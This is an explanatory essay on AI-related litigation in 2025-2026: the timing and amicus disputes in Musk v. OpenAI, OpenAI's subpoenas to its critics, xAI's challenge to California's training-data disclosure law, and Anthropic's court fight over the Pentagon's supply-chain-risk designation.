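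No one had filed a notice of appeal by August 2026, so there were no appeal briefs from the parties or from amici. Musk's pending request for a separate final judgment relies on Rule 54(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires the judge to find "no just reason for delay", as Mondaq explained. The mediation that Gonzalez Rogers ordered in July covers all claims that don't yet have a final judgment, so the parties could settle the trust claim before any appeal.

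A separate appeal by xAI, one of Musk's companies, has gone further. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that xAI filed a notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit in July 2026, after a judge dismissed its suit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. That suit does not concern OpenAI's charitable mission.

If Musk appeals, he will have trouble overturning the finding itself. The date by which someone should have known something is a question of fact, and appeals courts overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error. The appeals judges, who did not watch Musk, Altman and Brockman testify, would have to be firmly convinced that Gonzalez Rogers made a mistake, not merely inclined to decide differently. She hinted at this difficulty after the verdict, according to Goldman.

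Musk's better chance is to argue that the judge applied the wrong law, because the Ninth Circuit decides legal questions for itself. He could say that the 2023 investment was a separate breach with its own three-year time limit, as in the copier case. If the appeals court agreed, it might revive part of his trust claim even if he had known about everything before 2021. His lawyers would normally need to have made this argument at trial. OpenAI would answer that the 2023 deal only extended an arrangement Musk had known about since 2019.

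Musk could also challenge how the judge used the jury. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. Federal rules require a judge who uses an advisory jury to make her own findings of fact, and "substantial evidence" is the standard judges usually apply when reviewing a binding jury verdict. Musk could argue that the judge deferred to the jurors when she should have decided for herself. But the Ninth Circuit would probably only ask her for fuller findings, and she has already given her view of the evidence.

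Even if Musk won completely on timing, the questions the jury did not reach would still have to be decided. He would have to prove that a trust existed and was breached, and OpenAI could again raise the defense of laches, based on his delay.

### How long an attorney general has

Attorneys general have more time than donors. Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the state's attorney general ten years after a claim arises to sue over a charitable trust. If OpenAI broke such a trust when it created the subsidiary in March 2019, he could sue until March 2029. In Delaware, the attorney general could try to rely on an old common-law rule that limitation periods don't run against the state unless a statute says so.

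The difference makes sense because a donor who fails to act loses only his own claim, while the public should not lose a charity because one official was slow to investigate it. The longer period may not matter much for OpenAI, however, because both attorneys general let the October 2025 restructuring go ahead and would find it awkward to tell a judge now that the structure has been unlawful since 2019.

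California's refusal to make Musk a relator may have deprived him of some of this extra time. He could have sued in the state's name and argued that he had ten years instead of three. But the section refers to actions "brought by the Attorney General", and OpenAI would certainly have disputed that a relator's suit qualifies.

### Suing too early

A donor who sued in March 2019, as soon as OpenAI announced the capped-profit subsidiary, would have had a weak case. Charities are generally allowed to own businesses, the nonprofit was still in control, and OpenAI had said publicly that the mission would come before profit. The donor might have feared that investors would eventually push OpenAI into careless releases, but federal courts do not decide disputes about things that may never happen. The donor would also have had little evidence. Brockman's private notes and the details of the asset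 transfer became public only because Musk's lawsuit forced OpenAI to hand over documents.

A suit over a single event cannot be both too early and too late, because the limitation period starts only once there is a claim to bring. But a donor may choose the wrong event. If he waits for a clear breach, a court may decide years later that an earlier, more ambiguous step should have prompted him to sue. He also does not have to wait for a change to be complete. Gonzalez Rogers did not reject Musk's challenge to the December 2024 plan as premature, and offered him a trial on it before OpenAI had carried it out.

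A donor with doubts can also ask the charity for a tolling agreement, a contract that pauses the limitation period while the two sides talk. Musk could have asked for one in September 2020, when Altman was reassuring him. If OpenAI had refused, he would have known not to rely on the reassurance.

The discovery rule would treat a broken promise about safety testing differently from a change of corporate structure. OpenAI announced its subsidiary publicly, which gave donors reason to ask questions. If managers secretly skipped a safety test, the time limit for suing might not start to run until an employee spoke up or an accident exposed it. A plaintiff could then sue later, but OpenAI might already have released the model.

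## Outside briefs in the OpenAI case

An amicus brings no claim, so she does not need standing and no limitation period applies to her. Amicus briefs therefore appealed to people who thought OpenAI's restructuring was dangerous but could not sue over it. An advocacy group, Delaware's attorney general and a group of twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file briefs in Musk's case. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the briefs from the advocacy group and the attorney general but refused the employees' brief.

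### How a brief reaches a trial judge

Federal appeals courts have a rule on amicus briefs that covers length, deadlines and what the author must disclose. The civil rules for federal trial courts have no equivalent. Someone who wants to file in a trial court asks for permission through a motion for leave and usually attaches the brief, so the judge can read it before deciding whether to accept it.

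The advocacy group Encode filed its motion on 27 December 2024. It opened by stating that Musk's side consented to the brief, while OpenAI, Microsoft and two individual defendants with Microsoft ties did not. Microsoft also filed a separate opposition, which appears in Law360's list of documents from the case. A court can still accept a brief when a party objects.

Encode then disclosed that no party's lawyer had written any of the brief and that nobody except Encode and its lawyers had given money intended to pay for it. Such disclosures are meant to stop a party from buying extra pages of argument under someone else's name. They do not cover an organization's general funding, so a group could truthfully make the same statement even if a competitor paid its rent and salaries.

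Encode's lawyers argued that trial judges have "broad discretion" over amici. They cited *Levin Richmond Terminal Corp. v. City of Richmond*, a 2020 decision in which Gonzalez Rogers had let amici file. They also quoted another decision from her court on the "great liberality" that judges generally show towards requests to file. There is no fixed test, so a judge can refuse a brief simply because she doesn't expect it to help.

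Even an accepted brief gives its author very little power. An amicus can argue only about the claims the parties have brought, and cannot call or question witnesses, demand documents, or appeal. If Musk and OpenAI had settled, Encode could not have stopped them. Anyone who wants those powers must ask to intervene, which means becoming a party and normally requires their own legal interest in the dispute.

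### Encode's argument for an injunction

Encode supported only one of Musk's four requests, the one to stop the restructuring, and took no position on his competition claims. Its seven-page brief addressed the public interest, one of the four *Winter* factors.

Encode's brief began with *Stormans v. Selecky*, a 2009 Ninth Circuit decision that the public interest matters if an injunction could affect people outside the case. Encode argued that the safety of advanced AI was plainly such an interest. Its best evidence was Altman's signature on a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It also cited opinion polls, including a late-2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

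Citing the chief executive's signature was a good choice, because OpenAI could hardly tell the judge that its own chief executive was exaggerating. The polls added much less, because they show that people are worried about AI but not that OpenAI's legal form affects the danger.

Encode tried to make that connection by comparing the duties of a charity's directors with those of a public benefit corporation's (PBC's) directors. It relied on *Oberly v. Kirby* and a later Delaware decision, *Gassis v. Corkery*, for the rule that a charity's board owes fiduciary duties to the charity's beneficiaries. A PBC's directors instead balance the public benefit against profit, and under Delaware's statute they owe the public no duty because of that benefit. Encode wrote that OpenAI's duty to humanity "would evaporate".

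The comparison is mostly right, but Encode overstated both sides. It described the existing nonprofit as "bound by law to ensure the safety of advanced AI". Safety was part of the nonprofit's mission, which Delaware News (2025) summarizes as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, including by developing and distributing it safely. But the directors could decide how much caution that mission required. Encode also left out the third interest that a PBC's directors must weigh, that of the people the company's conduct affects. Even so, a PBC's directors are less constrained, because they may trade the mission against returns rather than having to serve it.

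In its last argument, Encode used OpenAI's own predictions to claim that control over AGI was a priceless charitable asset. OpenAI had warned investors that it may be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world", and Altman had said that AGI would "get built exactly once". If both predictions are correct, no payment could make up for losing control, because the money might become worthless and there would be no second chance to control AGI.

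The argument depends on the judge believing the predictions. A judge who took them for marketing would see OpenAI as just a valuable company, and courts routinely put a price on companies. Encode could answer that OpenAI should not be allowed to tell a judge something different from what it tells investors.

Two days after filing, Encode (2024) published statements of support from Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who later testified at the trial. Hinton warned that letting OpenAI drop its commitments "when it becomes inconvenient" would send a bad message to other developers. Russell said the nonprofit would be "giving up its own reason for existing". Neither statement was in the brief, so Encode gave the judge only lawyers' argument, without expert evidence.

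### What Delaware's attorney general wanted

Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported on 2 January that Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had used an amicus brief to disclose that her office was looking into the restructuring. Long extracts from the brief appear in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, an essay that a pseudonymous non-lawyer posted on the Effective Altruism Forum after the March 2025 ruling. Jennings did not ask the judge to do anything. She wrote that she had not reached any conclusions and took "no position on the propriety of a preliminary injunction".

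She listed what she was examining:

- whether the restructuring would destroy or weaken the charitable purpose of OpenAI's assets
- whether the new for-profit would keep to that purpose
- whether OpenAI's directors were meeting their fiduciary duties
- whether the deal was entirely fair to the nonprofit, if that strict test applied

If Jennings found a problem, she would ask OpenAI to change the terms or, if necessary, seek an injunction herself. She thus let Gonzalez Rogers know that the court was not the public's only protection, and publicly warned OpenAI. The essay's writer wondered whether Jennings was also hinting that attorneys general should decide these questions.

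Musk welcomed Delaware's investigation of OpenAI but complained that the state had already failed to do its job, as Mealey's reported in *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025). He added that Delaware could not protect him, Zilis or xAI, could not regulate Microsoft, and had no special competence in federal law.

Musk was right about the competition claims, which had nothing to do with supervising a charity. His argument about OpenAI's mission was weaker, because Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, according to Delaware News, and in OpenAI's case those are "all of humanity". Her interest was not very sudden either, since she had begun the review on 9 October 2024, five weeks before Musk expanded his complaint.

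Gonzalez Rogers accepted Jennings's brief and let Musk file his response to it, in the same order in which she accepted Encode's.

### The former employees

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief through Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. According to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025), most had worked on AI safety, alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or policy. They worked at the company between 2018 and 2024.

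The former employees' main argument was close to Encode's. They wrote that if the nonprofit accepted a structure that took away its controlling role, "that would fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). They also described what OpenAI had told its staff. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reported that they considered the nonprofit structure a critical condition of their involvement. MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025) summarized their brief, which argued that losing this structure would betray employees and donors who had relied on OpenAI's commitments.

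One of the twelve, the researcher Todor Markov, attached a three-page signed declaration. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about OpenAI's practice of making departing employees sign lifetime promises not to criticize it. He concluded from this that Altman was probably lying about other important things too. He had come to see the Charter as "a smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff and did nothing to restrain the company.

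OpenAI did not respond directly to the accusations about Altman. It told Goldman that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that its business would take the same legal form as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work".

Markov infers one lie from another, which is not strong evidence that the mission was a fraud. But he and the others could describe from experience how OpenAI had used its mission to recruit people, which neither Musk nor Encode could do. These firsthand accounts may be why Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief in May, in a footnote to her ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss. She wrote that it "contains factual assertions" and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues" that she needed to resolve.

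### Why she took Encode's brief and not theirs

| | Encode | Delaware's attorney general | Former employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 December 2024 | By 2 January 2025 | 11 April 2025 |
| What the judge had to decide | Preliminary injunction | Preliminary injunction | Motions to dismiss |
| Position | For the injunction on restructuring | None | Against dismissal |
| Main content | Legal argument, public documents, polls | The state's own review | First-hand accounts of OpenAI's promises |
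| Result | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |

The parties' consent doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI and Microsoft had refused to consent to Encode's brief as well.

Both Encode's brief and the employees' brief contained facts, but of different kinds. Encode's facts, which included poll results and one of Altman's text messages, were either about public opinion in general or taken from documents that OpenAI had published or filed. The employees were reporting what people inside OpenAI had said and done, which OpenAI might well dispute. A court normally hears disputed facts of that kind from witnesses, whom the other side can cross-examine. If Musk wanted the judge to have this evidence, he could ask the employees to testify.

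Timing seems to matter more. On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes the facts alleged in the complaint as true, so evidence for them cannot help her. On a motion for a preliminary injunction, she weighs evidence and has to consider the public interest. The refusal fits this explanation well, because Gonzalez Rogers tied it to the issues she needed to resolve on "the instant motions".

Five weeks before the employees filed their brief, the judge had refused to dismiss the trust claim for lack of standing. In that March 2025 order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she added that "further briefing on this topic is not necessary".

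Relevance was also a problem, because Musk had to prove what he intended when he gave the money. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018, the year the earliest of the twelve started work. OpenAI's later promises to its staff are weak evidence of what it had promised him, though they might have helped an attorney general show how OpenAI understood its mission.

The two kinds of explanation work together. If the employees had filed in December, the judge might well have accepted their brief, because she could consider untested evidence at that stage, as she did with the newspaper articles xAI submitted, although she gave them little weight. If Encode had filed in April, she would probably have rejected its brief, because the public interest was no longer at issue. This is an inference from three filings and one sentence of reasons, and another judge could easily have accepted every brief.

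### Looking for Encode's argument in the March order

It is easy to get a brief accepted, and acceptance does not mean that the judge used it. Gonzalez Rogers did not mention Encode or Jennings in her sixteen-page order refusing the injunction, and the word "safety" does not appear in it.

In considering the public interest, the judge relied on the purposes in OpenAI's certificates of incorporation, which she cited from the exhibits to Musk's complaint. Encode had not quoted the certificates, relying instead on a tax filing, the California registration form and the Charter, all of which refer to safety. The brief and the order share only one legal authority, *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell*, a standard citation for injunctions in the Ninth Circuit. She cited different pages of it for a different point.

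The closest she came to echoing Encode's brief was at the end, where she offered an early trial "given the public interest at stake and potential for harm" from an unlawful conversion. The brief might have strengthened her sense that the case mattered to the public. But the harm she had identified was the misuse of tax-subsidized donations, an argument she took from Musk's lawyers, not Encode. Judges also don't list everything that influences them, so the brief could have had an effect even though she didn't mention it.

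Federal agencies also filed a statement, supporting Musk's concerns about people with ties to both Microsoft and OpenAI's board, which Law360 covered in *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*. Gonzalez Rogers refused the part of the injunction that addressed these ties for lack of standing and did not mention the agencies' statement either.

Encode's larger difficulty was that it argued about a factor that would not decide the motion. Musk lost because the judge could not tell whether his gifts had created a trust. Encode had nothing to add on that question, which depended on old emails between other people.

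The best legal point in Encode's brief was the special duty that a charity's directors owe under *Oberly v. Kirby*. That duty doesn't depend on Musk's emails, but an attorney general is best placed to enforce it. Jennings cited the same decision in her brief as part of the test she was applying. Encode's argument was probably more useful to her than to the judge, and several of OpenAI's critics sent open letters to the attorneys general that spring.

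### Research on whether these briefs sway judges

Most of the research on outside briefs concerns the US Supreme Court, where outsiders file them in nearly every case. Joseph Kearney and Thomas Merrill studied fifty years of the Court's decisions in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (2000). A side with one or two supporting briefs seemed to do somewhat better when its opponent had none, but a bigger lead in briefs brought no further benefit. Sides supported by the federal government did especially well. These correlations may partly reflect lawyers choosing to support the side that already had the better case.

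In 2015, Paul Collins, Pamela Corley and Jesse Hamner used plagiarism-detection software to compare amicus briefs with the Supreme Court's opinions, and found that the justices borrowed more language from well-argued briefs. By that kind of measure, Encode's brief had no visible effect on the March order.

Kelly Lynch interviewed 70 former Supreme Court clerks, the young lawyers who read many of these briefs first, for *Best Friends?* (2004). The clerks found amicus briefs most useful in technical areas of law that the justices did not know well. A dispute about whether some emails created a trust is different, because Gonzalez Rogers could read the emails herself and an AI safety group had no special knowledge of what Musk had meant by "Agree on all".

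The Supreme Court might have been more willing to rely on the employees' factual claims. In *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (2014), Allison Orr Larsen criticized the justices for relying on claims in amicus briefs that nobody had tested at a trial. But those are usually general claims, about medicine or the economy for instance, rather than about what one of the parties said. A trial judge also has less excuse for relying on untested facts, because she can have witnesses questioned.

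It is hard to know how far this applies to a trial court. The Supreme Court sets rules for the whole country, so the justices have a reason to ask how a decision will affect people outside the case. A trial judge mostly has to settle one dispute on the evidence, and may go years without an amicus brief in an ordinary case. Linda Sandstrom Simard included trial judges in a survey published in 2008, and the judges tended to value amici who offered legal arguments that the parties had left out. That is close to the reason Gonzalez Rogers gave for refusing the employees.

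### Helping the court or helping Musk

Richard Posner, then chief judge of the Seventh Circuit, thought most amicus briefs were an abuse. When he refused one in *Ryan v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1997), he wrote that an amicus should be a "friend of the court, not friend of a party", and complained that amicus briefs usually come from a party's allies and only lengthen that party's argument.

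OpenAI had a more pointed version of this complaint because the party was a competitor. In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI accused Musk of using X for "a campaign of harassment and misinformation". A brief that helped him get an injunction would also have helped his company xAI, whatever its author intended. Answering the brief would also have taken some of OpenAI's resources.

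The filers had several replies. Encode had backed only the request about restructuring, and it disclosed that Musk had not paid for or written the brief. Markov by then worked at Anthropic, another competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could "lose a lot of money" if Musk won. His willingness to argue against his own financial interest is a fairly good sign that he believed his argument.

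Encode could also criticize how little the PBC form requires. Musk had reason to avoid that argument because he had founded xAI as a PBC, and his lawyers told the judge that he had started it to pursue his commitment to open-source AI.

Samuel Alito, then an appeals judge, had already answered Posner in *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2002). He saw no reason for an amicus to be impartial when the parties aren't. He also thought judges should usually let briefs in, because they can ignore a useless brief but can't benefit from a good one they have turned away. That is sensible for judges, who lose only a few minutes, but it doesn't address the harm to a safety group of looking like Musk's ally. Jennings avoided that by supporting neither side. Encode could have done the same and written only about the legal duties of a charity's directors, but then it couldn't have asked for the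 order it wanted.

### The subpoenas

OpenAI treated some of its critics as possible allies of Musk. In early August 2025, it served one subpoena on the organization Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and a party's lawyers can send one to someone outside the case without first asking the judge. Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI gets conspiracy brained, sues nonprofits*, is misleading because OpenAI was not suing the people it subpoenaed.

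Calvin described the experience in an October post, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. A sheriff's deputy had come to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Among other things, OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies, which Encode had worked on. OpenAI had also asked for documents about Musk and Meta. According to Gizmodo, Calvin had none. He believed OpenAI was using its dispute with Musk as a "pretext" to intimidate critics, and denied that Musk had anything to do with Encode.

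On 19 August, OpenAI also served a subpoena on Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. He found out when his roommate texted him that a man was at the door with legal papers, Field (2025) wrote in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. His group had produced a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* described the subpoena as nearly identical to the one Encode received. It covered communications with journalists and lawmakers.

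Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk early on and become part of the wider case, so OpenAI wanted to find any conflicts of interest or links to competitors. He called delivery by a sheriff standard procedure, and said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only commented on how it would fit with other standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accused the groups of dodging the question of "who is really funding them". Someone from one of the groups answered that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that they "actually care about this".

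The question about funding was fair. Encode's December disclosure covered only the brief, and OpenAI had countersued Musk in April for trying to slow down its business. Proof that he was secretly paying its critics could have helped that claim. But OpenAI could have asked for records of payments from Musk and Meta, and for messages with them. It is much harder to see why it needed all of Calvin's messages about a whistleblower bill to find out whether Musk was paying him.

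A court ruling from the same month weakened part of OpenAI's case for its requests. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a federal magistrate judge, who handles disputes over evidence, blocked OpenAI for the time being from seeking more material on Musk's $97.4 billion bid and any part Meta had played in it. The ruling was about the bid, so it did not settle whether Encode or The Midas Project had to hand anything over.

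Filing an amicus brief is at most a partial explanation for the subpoenas. They arrived seven months after Encode's brief, and OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, which was not among the groups that had filed on the injunction, so staying out of court would not have protected a critic of OpenAI. Filing did give OpenAI a justification, however, because Kwon cited Encode's support for Musk to explain why it was a target.

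The cost was also unequal. Objecting to a subpoena, negotiating a narrower version or asking a judge to cancel it usually takes a lawyer. OpenAI already had a large legal team on the case, while Johnston was running an organization alone. He said the organization had never spoken to Musk or taken money from him, and had written that Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". He added that he would have been happy to tell OpenAI this if it had asked.

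Johnston also said that insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of news reports about the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. He suggested that making a group uninsurable could restrict its speech, just as intimidation could. This is his own account, and he had no proof that OpenAI intended the result. A judge who cancelled the subpoena could not have ordered an insurer to cover the group.

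## Outside briefs in other AI cases

Encode and the former OpenAI employees tried to raise safety concerns in a lawsuit over what some founders had promised a donor. Outsiders have more opportunity to raise such concerns when a developer is fighting a government, because the judge has to consider why the government acted and whom its action affects. Two such disputes reached federal appeals courts in 2026. Musk's company xAI wants to block a California law that makes AI developers describe their training data. Anthropic wants to overturn the Pentagon's decision to treat it as a security risk, made after the company refused to lift two limits on military use of its model, Claude. Both companies rely on the First Amendment's protection of speech from government interference.

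### California's training-data law

California enacted the law, AB 2013, in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must publish a "high-level summary" of its training data. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, the summary must cover where the data came from, who owns it, roughly how much there is, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work. Developers can keep the datasets and the model's design secret. The law has no penalties of its own, so the attorney general would have to enforce it through California's general law on unfair competition.

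xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta three days before the law took effect. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists three constitutional claims: that the law forces xAI to speak, that it takes the company's property (its trade secrets) without compensation, and that it is too vague.

A government normally can't force people to speak, but it can require some disclosures, such as ingredient lists on food. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells if the rule reasonably serves a state interest and isn't unduly burdensome. When *Zauderer* doesn't apply, judges require much stronger reasons, and the state often loses.

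xAI therefore has good reason to argue that a description of its data is more than a product label. Musk's social media company, X, won a similar argument at the Ninth Circuit in 2024, over a California law that made platforms report how they define hate speech and extremism. But a definition of extremism is a political judgment, and the approximate size of a dataset is not.

Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court in Los Angeles refused to block California's AI training-transparency law at xAI's request on 4 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quoted his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown what was special about its own. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which made it harder for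 xAI to argue that nobody could comply without helping competitors.

Bernal also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). Under *Winter*, that was not enough for an injunction. xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). California answered that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, Law360 reported.

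### The coalition and the Knight Institute

Tyler Whitmer, one of Encode's lawyers in the OpenAI case, founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that works on laws to make new technology safer. On 22 July 2026, LASST and 28 other groups and individuals filed a brief supporting California. Several of the 28 had also opposed OpenAI's restructuring, including Encode, Stuart Russell, and Lawrence Lessig, who had represented the former employees. Most of the others came from outside AI safety, including child-protection groups, privacy campaigners and First Amendment scholars.

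The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a member of the coalition, summarized the brief in *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The coalition compared the summaries to ingredient labels and argued that *Zauderer* therefore applied. It added that the burden was small, because xAI had already complied without apparent harm and could publish any extra context.

The coalition raised safety by pointing to the state's reasons for the law, which included public health, privacy, and preventing the sexual exploitation of children, since abuse images have turned up in AI training data. LASST gave the example of a parent who wants to know whether the chatbot on a child's phone was trained on harmful material. Whitmer said more broadly that transparency about how companies develop and deploy AI was "critical to public safety".

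This is mostly safety in the sense of consumer protection. A summary of training data might show that a developer used people's medical records, but it would not show whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The coalition linked the case to catastrophic risks less directly, through LASST's warning that the decision would affect other transparency laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks.

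The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a narrower brief on the same side. It argued that governments should have "substantial leeway" to require accurate and useful information about commercial products, and asked the court to uphold Bernal's ruling on the First Amendment claim. When the institute announced the brief, it talked about informed choices and did not mention safety. Its support may still help California more than another safety group's would, because a judge might expect a free-speech group to side with a company that says the state is compelling it to speak.

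At the hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit judges seemed skeptical of xAI's challenge, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Ten days later, they had not published a decision, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). No ruling has therefore adopted either brief. Bernal ruled more than four months before LASST's brief existed, so he could not have cited it.

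### How Anthropic's usage limits became a legal dispute

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Gonzalez Rogers also sits, recounted the history of the Anthropic dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

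In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with surveillance data. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

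On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might expose government systems to spying or sabotage. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. The formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes.

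Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March because the statutes have different routes for challenges. Its complaint in California had five counts:

- Hegseth's directive and the designation broke the statute and had no reasonable basis.
- The government had punished Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment.
- Trump had exceeded his powers.
- Anthropic had received no hearing before the punishment, violating the Fifth Amendment.
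- Other agencies had unlawfully cut off their dealings with the company.

Its petition to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, made similar arguments about the designation under the other statute.

The Pentagon had a reasonable concern, since a military needs to know that a supplier's product will work on any lawful mission, and voters did not elect Anthropic to decide which missions those are. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made this case against Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He wrote that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". But this is mainly a reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. It doesn't explain why a contractor should have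 to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

### The brief by OpenAI and Google employees

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, signing in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic on the day it sued. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. OpenAI had just announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, so its employees were supporting a competitor whose loss could have helped their employer.

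The OpenAI and Google employees who filed a brief supporting Anthropic called the designation "an improper and arbitrary use of power", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI and Google employees defend Anthropic in lawsuit against U.S government* (2026). They argued that companies find it harder to invest when the government might suddenly blacklist them. They also argued that the blacklisting "chills professional debate on the benefits and risks of frontier AI systems", as quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*. If a developer can lose billions of dollars after warning that its model is unfit for some purpose, other developers and their staff have a reason to withhold similar warnings, and the public would hear less from the people who know the systems best.

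Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August 2026. She twice cited a brief by 38 employees of major AI companies, which contains the same phrase about professional debate. She used it first to describe the effects of the government's actions and then when applying the First Amendment test, which asks whether the punishment would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking. She quoted a brief by technology trade associations at greater length.

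The employees' brief helped on the easiest part of the case, since the government had not disputed that its actions would discourage speech. The government argued that a negotiating position was not protected speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had said nothing in public. Lin rejected these arguments mainly on the government's own documents, and could have written that part of the ruling without any outside brief. The usage limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon gave Anthropic a high security clearance, and in the memo justifying the designation, the government complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

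Still, Lin used the kind of firsthand claims that Gonzalez Rogers had refused to accept from OpenAI's former employees. She probably did so because the legal test made the claims relevant and nobody contested them. The OpenAI and Google employees described how the government's actions affected people like themselves, whereas Markov and his colleagues accused Altman of lying.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

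Outsiders filed many more briefs in Washington. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit accepted eight of them and refused to suspend the designation in a single order. That *Order* (2026) includes outside briefs among the papers the judges considered. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing military purchases "during an active military conflict". The Clearinghouse's docket shows that 15 briefs later supported Anthropic on the merits, including the employees' brief and one from 149 former judges, while only Thayer's supported the government.

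Anthropic lost its case in Washington by two votes to one on 25 September. The statute at issue lists sabotage, malicious tampering and data theft, and the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the whole list concerned bad motives. Judge Gregory Katsas disagreed, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In his reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it, whatever the developer's reasons. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that he wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might do this to block work the Pentagon considered necessary.

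Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quoted her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The two courts could reach different results on the designations partly because the statute in the California case requires an "adversary" and the one in the Washington case does not. They did disagree about free speech. Lin found retaliation, and the D.C. Circuit majority rejected that claim.

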